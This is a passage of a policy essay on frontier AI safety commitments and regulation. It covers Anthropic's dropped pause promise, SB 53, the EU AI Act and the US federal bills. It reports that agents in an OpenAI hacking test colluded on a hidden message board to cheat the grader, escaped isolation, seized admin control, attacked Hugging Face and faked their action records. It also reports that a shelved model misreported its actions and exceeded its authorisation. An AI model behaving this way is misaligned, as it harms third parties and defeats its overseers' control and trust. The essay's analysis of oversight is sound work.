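The other five companies in the index also failed on existential safety. These grades can't be compared directly with the percentages, because Wang and colleagues gave points for published evidence, while the panel judged whether a company's efforts were good enough. Nobody has a criterion for "good enough" in existential safety, so the grades depend heavily on who is on the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share the institute's serious worries about advanced AI. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades. Four of the nine companies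 didn't answer the institute's survey, and the French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises labs that let others download and modify their models.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This finding depends much less on the panel's opinions. The institute also found that OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted it to go ahead.

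### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change to its safety promise is the best documented. The company originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI says Anthropic would have had to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger.

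Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. The company must publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals aren't binding. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances let outside experts review it.

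Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
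- Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped, so it couldn't count on them to make other labs take the same precautions.
- Some of the protections might be impossible for one company to provide. A report by the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

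An Anthropic executive also argued that it made no sense to bind the company while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The index's reviewers accused the labs of changing the standards they had set for themselves, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore the promise. Anthropic's best reply is that it could have kept the promise in name only, because it had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels and could have defined them loosely enough to comply easily. It decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose, and openly changed the text instead.

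That defends Anthropic's honesty well, but it doesn't justify relying on such promises. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached the levels where it expected compliance to become that hard. The safeguards it had already introduced were ones it could manage. Its leaders may care about the danger as much as they did in 2023. If so, their buy-in wasn't enough to preserve the promise under competition. That would weaken the case for relying on buy-in more than if the leaders had never been sincere.

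Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September 2026, fits the case for buy-in better. The company had planned to release the model in October, for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, and no law required it to stop. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's own tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it was authorised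 to do without checking first.

After the tests, OpenAI still had to judge how much overstepping was too much. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A legislator could hardly have written the acceptable amount of overstepping into a law a year earlier.

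However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and the company was already under scrutiny for other incidents. The decision shows that a lab will give up a release for safety when an unsafe model would also be a bad product. It is weaker evidence of what a lab would do with a model that pleases its users but might be dangerous in some rare situation. OpenAI also planned to keep refining the underlying model after stopping the release. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated less often than any other in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the company's work on the problem helped.

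### The warnings before the break-in

Earlier that summer, OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Nobody had meant to include impossible tasks, but 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

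Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The agents were trying to trick the software that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how that software worked, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions.

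OpenAI's report gives the order of events:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board during training, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
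- **5 July.** Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July.** Agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet again.
- **11–13 July.** They broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it.
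- **20 July.** After another alert the day before, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible and stopped the test.

OpenAI had much of the information it needed by 5 July, but the leaders in charge of responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A warning had been lost in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident.

The company that resumed its tests in July shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Senior safety staff had time to think about that decision, and the public would eventually see the result. In June, whoever was on call had to decide while the test was still running. This difference supports Raymond Arnold's argument that a safety plan fails unless everyone with any power at the lab is ready to stop. A lab's leaders can adopt that attitude more easily than they can make sure the person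 answering an alert on a Saturday shares it.

OpenAI became more careful after the break-in, as companies in other dangerous industries have done after accidents. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks. It also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Under a new rule, staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

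Another agent got onto the internet during training on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded much better than in July, but still slowly, given that its staff were supposed to pause after half an hour of doubt. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

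### Whether a rule could have prevented it

A law could have banned agents from leaving their test environment or attacking other companies. It would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to be careful, but it wouldn't have revealed the weakness that made the break-in possible. OpenAI had already tried to keep the agents isolated, and they got out because nobody knew about that weakness.

A duty to test models before using them might not have helped either, since the agents escaped during such a test. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, attempts to break into its systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A law that made labs keep those safeguards on would have reduced the danger but spoiled the measurement. A better law would have required stronger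 isolation whenever a lab switched them off.

The most promising rule would require a lab to treat it as a warning when a system gains access its testers didn't give it. The lab would have to stop testing or training that system, tell an outside body, and restart only with that body's permission. Nobody would have to define existential safety or know why the system did it. The rule would have applied in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 27 June the staff on call already knew what the agents were doing but judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop the test, which the rule would have required them to do anyway.

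The rule would certainly have caused a delay, and might well have prevented the break-in, depending on how the outside body handled the restart. By 6 July OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and reported one of them to the software's maker. A hurried official might have accepted that, but a careful one would have asked why the agents kept trying to get out, and might have discovered the earlier message board and the impossible tasks.

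It could also have stopped a lot of harmless work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If labs had to halt for every minor breach, staff might start treating the rule the way the virus researchers treated some of theirs. The law would therefore need to specify which kinds of access are serious, such as reaching the internet from a closed test or gaining administrator rights, which are much easier to define than a safe AI.

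One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Nobody could reasonably have expected legislators to foresee agents organising themselves on a message board to cheat on a hacking test. But a rule about unauthorised access only requires foreseeing that a capable system might break out to achieve its goals, which people had warned about for years.

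The rule works only if the escape leaves traces. These agents tried to alter their records to make their cheating look legitimate, but the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the original transcripts. A more capable system might succeed, and then nothing would trigger the rule.

### An investigation on the company's terms

The public knows most of this because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The company decided which dates and questions the three investigators would cover, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of their work. They worked at its offices for six days. They could not question the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down. They also had to leave much of the analysis to other AI models, which they described as often unreliable. Greenblatt listed the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards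 among the subjects their agreement did not cover.

OpenAI was fairly generous within those limits. It invited the investigators back twice when their data was incomplete, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they feared discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

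Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar problem when the factories they inspected could replace them the following year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report proposed requiring labs to submit to an independent investigation whenever an incident passes a preset severity threshold, as happens after an aircraft accident. Investigations would then depend much less on the lab's goodwill.

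### A short and one-sided record

The evidence on buy-in comes from a handful of companies over about three years, and they reported most of it themselves. It probably makes them look better than they are, because a lab has much more reason to announce that it shelved a model for safety than that its staff considered stopping and decided to carry on. Outsiders learned about the alert of 27 June only because the events that followed were too big to hide.

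The absence of a catastrophe so far proves very little because the record is short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each had a safety framework for about three years, or about nine lab-years in total. If the years were independent, we could say with 95% confidence only that each lab's annual risk of catastrophe was below about 28%. Nobody thinks the risk was near that high, but they believe this for reasons other than the clean record.

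No one can count the catastrophes that a framework has prevented, either. If Anthropic's filters stopped someone from making a biological weapon, that person may have given up without anyone knowing. A more useful record would list every time a model came close to a danger threshold or escaped a restriction, and what the lab decided to do, including decisions to carry on. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them. Labs could start doing this now, but those that don't care about safety would have to be forced to.

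## What the first binding laws and the pending bills ask of labs

The first laws that bind frontier labs turn some of the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. A lab must publish a safety framework and follow it, but it still decides most of what the framework contains.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited labs from releasing or using models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to a state Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to remove it.

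The "unreasonable risk" standard doesn't define safety either, but it would have let a court decide that a lab had done too little. The later laws left that power out. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring labs to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as the leading labs already did.

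### California and New York

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things:

- what thresholds it uses to decide that a model's abilities could be catastrophic
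- what precautions it takes, and how it judges whether they are adequate
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get round its oversight

The law sets no thresholds and no minimum precautions, and no official can reject a framework for being too weak. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish a framework, breaks its own, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

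A lab may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Holding a lab to its current framework can also be hard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

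New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles SB 53. It gives labs less time than SB 53 does to report incidents, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois also has a frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. One of the ways it lists for this to happen is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large labs must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each lab decides how to assess whether a model would evade control and how much of that risk to accept.

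The duty to report incidents is narrow. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm. In California, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. But that clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception and applies only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk," and a lab's lawyers could dispute whether each part applies.

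### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives officials more room to disagree with a lab. The company behind a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't say how much mitigation is enough. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

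A code of practice published in July 2025 gives labs one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Every lab that signs the safety chapter must consider loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The lab then divides the risk into tiers, mostly by what the model can do, explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and adds a safety margin. It must not go ahead if the model fails the lab's own criteria.

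This is close to a safety case. The one large difference is that the lab doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept its reasoning, which it sends to the Commission's AI Office around the time it releases the model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
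| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who judges whether precautions are adequate | The lab | Mainly the lab, with a state office overseeing it | The lab first, then the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
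| What the lab decides about loss of control | Tests, thresholds and acceptable risk | Tests, thresholds and acceptable risk | Tests, tiers and acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge |

### Verifiers with a licence

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

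The oldest of the three is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In its July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a lab's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

That is a reasonable principle, but independent verifiers could not be expected to agree on whether a model meets it. Suppose a new model will probably save a million lives through better medicine. Counting only lives, it fails if its chance of killing all eight billion people is above 1 in 8,000. A verifier who puts that chance at 1 in a million will pass the model, one who puts it at 1 in 100 will fail it, and no existing test can settle which is right.

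The bill deals with this by licensing people to make the judgement:

1. An organisation that wants to be a verifier sends the Commerce Department a plan with the tests and measures it would use, and how it would keep them up to date.
2. An under secretary grants a licence after finding that the plan is adequate and the organisation is independent of the AI industry.
3. Any lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier.
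4. The verifier reports to the lab and the government at least every six months. It covers models the lab uses internally as well as released ones, and recommends corrections.
5. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier has passed fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had found the problem and the lab ignored its advice.

Supporters like the bill because it doesn't settle technical questions in statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for leaving those questions to outside experts. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, said that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will work, but writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't.

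A verifier who passes models that help with cyberattacks can be held accountable after an attack, since there will be more attacks and more verifiers. This cannot work for a verifier who misjudges the risk of extinction. The under secretary could still revoke a licence over weak methods, but would need to recognise them before a failure.

The lab also chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, much as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The FRONTIER Act requires rules on conflicts of interest and sends the verifier's report to the government and the lab at the same time, which is better than the old Gujarat system. Adding the reform's random assignment of verifiers and central fund to pay them would be a small and probably valuable change to the bill.

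If a verifier finds something alarming, the government could use its strongest power only at a late stage. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines that as a present or impending catastrophic risk, which adds little precision. Fathom wants the government to be able to make labs fix known gaps earlier.

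The bill's July text lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power. It also requires a lab to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has lost control of a model, whether or not anyone was harmed. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. A report by 8 July would have reached the government three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control," and staff who thought they had fixed the problem might not have used those words for it.

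Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but the revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also widens incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues still consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

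### Permission and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a lab to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime. The bill would rely on an official's decision in place of the missing safety criterion. As with a safety case, a model would stay unreleased by default if nobody could vouch for it.

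A smaller bill shows how easily drafters can reverse this default. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a lab could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. A lab could therefore release a model whose safety was still uncertain, and this would be more likely if the agency were short of staff. Gottheimer makes a good argument that private verifiers can't replace a government review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

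The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators more access to AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would station evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Jacobs said in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that the government would also get emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger."

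Evaluators paid by the government would avoid the problem that Boeing's inspectors had, and they could notice things that a six-monthly report would leave out, such as an alert that the on-call staff decided to ignore. They would still have to judge what the ignored alert meant. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The ability of OpenAI's models to control their written reasoning went from a reassuring level to a worrying one in well under a year.

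| Proposal | Whose judgement replaces a written criterion | What happens if nobody can tell whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the lab hires | The lab can usually carry on |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | The lab can't release the model without approval |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The lab can release it once the deadline has passed |
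| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the lab | The lab can usually carry on unless officials step in |

President Donald Trump's administration has mostly asked labs to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of the main companies signed an accord with Trump in September that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. Yet Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising what the administration already does. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government also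 put export controls on two Anthropic models earlier in the year and lifted them around the end of June. Officials are therefore already using their own judgement about particular models, with few published rules to guide them.

### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that goes further than what he had asked for in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals:

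- Labs would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with "employee-like access."
- Labs would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.
- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a still more advanced one.

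The plan covers internal use, which a simple release rule would miss. The waiting period works like a short pause with a fixed end date, and it requires only a way to decide which models are powerful enough to trigger it. It would give evaluators time to examine the model and slow recursive self-improvement when people are most likely to lose track of it. What happens after the wait depends on the government's power to block the model and on the thresholds. Somebody has to write those thresholds, which again raises the difficulty of specifying existential safety.

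Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but the company's lobbying has looked less demanding. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November outline is more demanding than the draft, so pressure from critics may have had some effect, or Amodei may have changed his mind about the danger.

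Some politicians think even the November plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their bill doesn't have to define safety, but it does have to define superintelligence. According to the summary that WLRN quotes, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that could dominate humans. Today's models already outperform most people at some mental tasks and fail at others, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough to meet the first criterion. The criterion about dominating humans is closer to what worries people, but it is harder to test.

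### A regulator that the labs run

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that most proposals rely on Congress or an agency to define safe AI in terms that will still apply to the next generation of models. He would have Congress create only the body that works out the details.

His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to FINRA, which writes binding rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves or changes the rules and hears appeals. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the Commission has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months.

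For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, which every major lab except xAI had joined by April 2026, and would make membership compulsory. Each lab would have a seat on the board beside independent directors, safety staff on loan from the labs would help write the audit rules, and industry fees would pay salaries that a government agency can't offer. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger, for example, the lab would have to run further tests. If the lab released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend it.

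Under this arrangement, labs could agree on precautions without breaking antitrust law, and careful labs would no longer lose ground to a company that stayed outside it. The rules could also change in weeks. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a regulator of this kind.

Thomas acknowledges that financial self-regulation has had scandals, including Bernie Madoff's fraud, and that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors and a government agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a small membership makes abuses easier to see. That seems right when one lab breaks a rule, but it is less convincing when all the labs want a lenient rule, as they might if a strict one would stop every new model. The nuclear industry's INPO had less reason to be lenient because its members barely competed.

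His example of a biological test is also well chosen, because testers can measure the ability it tests for. On loss of control, a self-regulatory body could pool what the labs' staff know and update its rules as they learn more. Until then, those rules would rest on the judgement of people whose employers want to release the model.

### Who should set the standards

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, rejected any arrangement of that kind in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies," set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits, including of models that labs use only internally, and for states to keep the right to go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed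 as an individual.

The letter makes a strong case about who should decide. It points out that companies control how far voluntary transparency goes, and that they have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. But it doesn't say what the standards should require on loss of control, so an agency given this power would start with the same gap in knowledge as the labs.

Critics of the bills mostly attack other parts of them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on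 the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which passed in 2025 alone, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three similar laws for a handful of frontier labs. NetChoice, another industry group, warned that audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real, though the July FRONTIER text lets labs impose security rules on their auditors.

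David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. A company that helps write its own rules deserves suspicion, and the leaked October draft is reason for more. But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory assessments may burden a newcomer more than Anthropic, but the waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs do little to keep competitors out.

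None of the federal bills is likely to become law quickly. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress hasn't passed by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax." If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

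### The first attempts at enforcement

Europe may be the first to test whether officials can judge a lab's precautions. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models hacked three companies during security tests. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

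Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents ran mostly on an unreleased model. Others can cite the Act's duty to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the law applied only from release. They can also cite the preamble's statement that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, although a preamble helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create duties by itself. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a lab whose test spills onto the open internet may have trouble arguing that the test was confined to the laboratory.

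If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the EU's law is weakest before release, which is when the break-in happened. An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." It might therefore not have applied to the break-in either.

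On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No law specifies how well a lab must isolate a hacking test, so if the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what a careful lab would have done, as the American judges did in the case of the tugboat without a radio. A ruling against OpenAI would give every lab a reason to isolate its tests better, but it could take years, and the court's evidence will come from an accident that everyone survived.

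## Whether to cooperate with a lab or oppose it

While California's case against OpenAI goes through the courts, regulators, outside evaluators, lab employees and campaigners have to decide whether to work with the labs or against them. The choice depends partly on whether a lab is responsible or reckless. It also depends on whether outsiders can tell if the lab has done what they asked, because threatening a lab achieves little if nobody can see whether it complied.

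### When each approach should work

Put together, the lab's willingness and the outsiders' ability to check give four situations. The table suggests an approach for each.

| | The lab is willing | The lab is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can check** | Either approach. A lab agrees to filter out requests for help with biological weapons, and outsiders try to get past the filter. | Compulsion. A lab would rather not report that its agents reached the internet, but an inspector can read its logs. |
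| **Outsiders can't check** | Cooperation. A lab searches its models for hidden aims and lets outside researchers help. | Limits on the activity. A lab makes a token search for hidden aims, so the government caps its computing power. |

Cooperation is usually the quicker way to get the filter in place, since a willing lab can switch it on this week and a law takes a year or more. A law is still worth having because the lab's leaders may change their minds when a competitor gets ahead. An inspector with a legal right to read the logs doesn't need the lab's goodwill, and a large enough fine makes concealment not worth the risk.

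Compulsion helps much less with hidden aims. A court can order a lab to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the lab's researchers say which results worry them. A willing lab can offer far more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

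If a lab only wanted to look careful, outsiders could not tell a search done for show from a serious one, so neither friendly advice nor fines would help. The government would have to restrict something it can see, such as how much computing power the lab uses.

This argument rests on reasoning alone, and it has some obvious weaknesses. A lab may gladly share test results but refuse to delay a release, so it may not be simply willing or unwilling to cooperate. Outsiders also have to guess how willing a lab is, and trusting an unwilling lab does far more harm than coercing a willing one. If it does 100 times as much harm, trust is the better bet only for someone more than 99% sure that the lab is willing. This favours coercion when the stakes include extinction, but only where coercion would work.

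Cooperating with a lab can expand what regulators are able to check. If researchers at a willing lab invent a reliable test for hidden aims in AI models, a regulator can later require all other labs to use it.

### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate if the firm doesn't respond, rather than choose between cooperation and coercion in advance. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base because it is used most often, and above it come warning letters, fines, criminal charges, and finally the suspension and loss of the firm's licence.

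Ayres and Braithwaite gave two reasons for starting with persuasion. Punishing managers who meant to comply makes them resentful and less open, and persuasion takes fewer resources, which leaves more for dealing with the firms that need punishing. But persuasion works mainly because firms know that penalties will follow if they don't comply. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that an agency with only one drastic penalty is weak, because firms can guess that politicians will never let the agency use it. This is a good argument against an AI law whose only real power is to shut a lab down.

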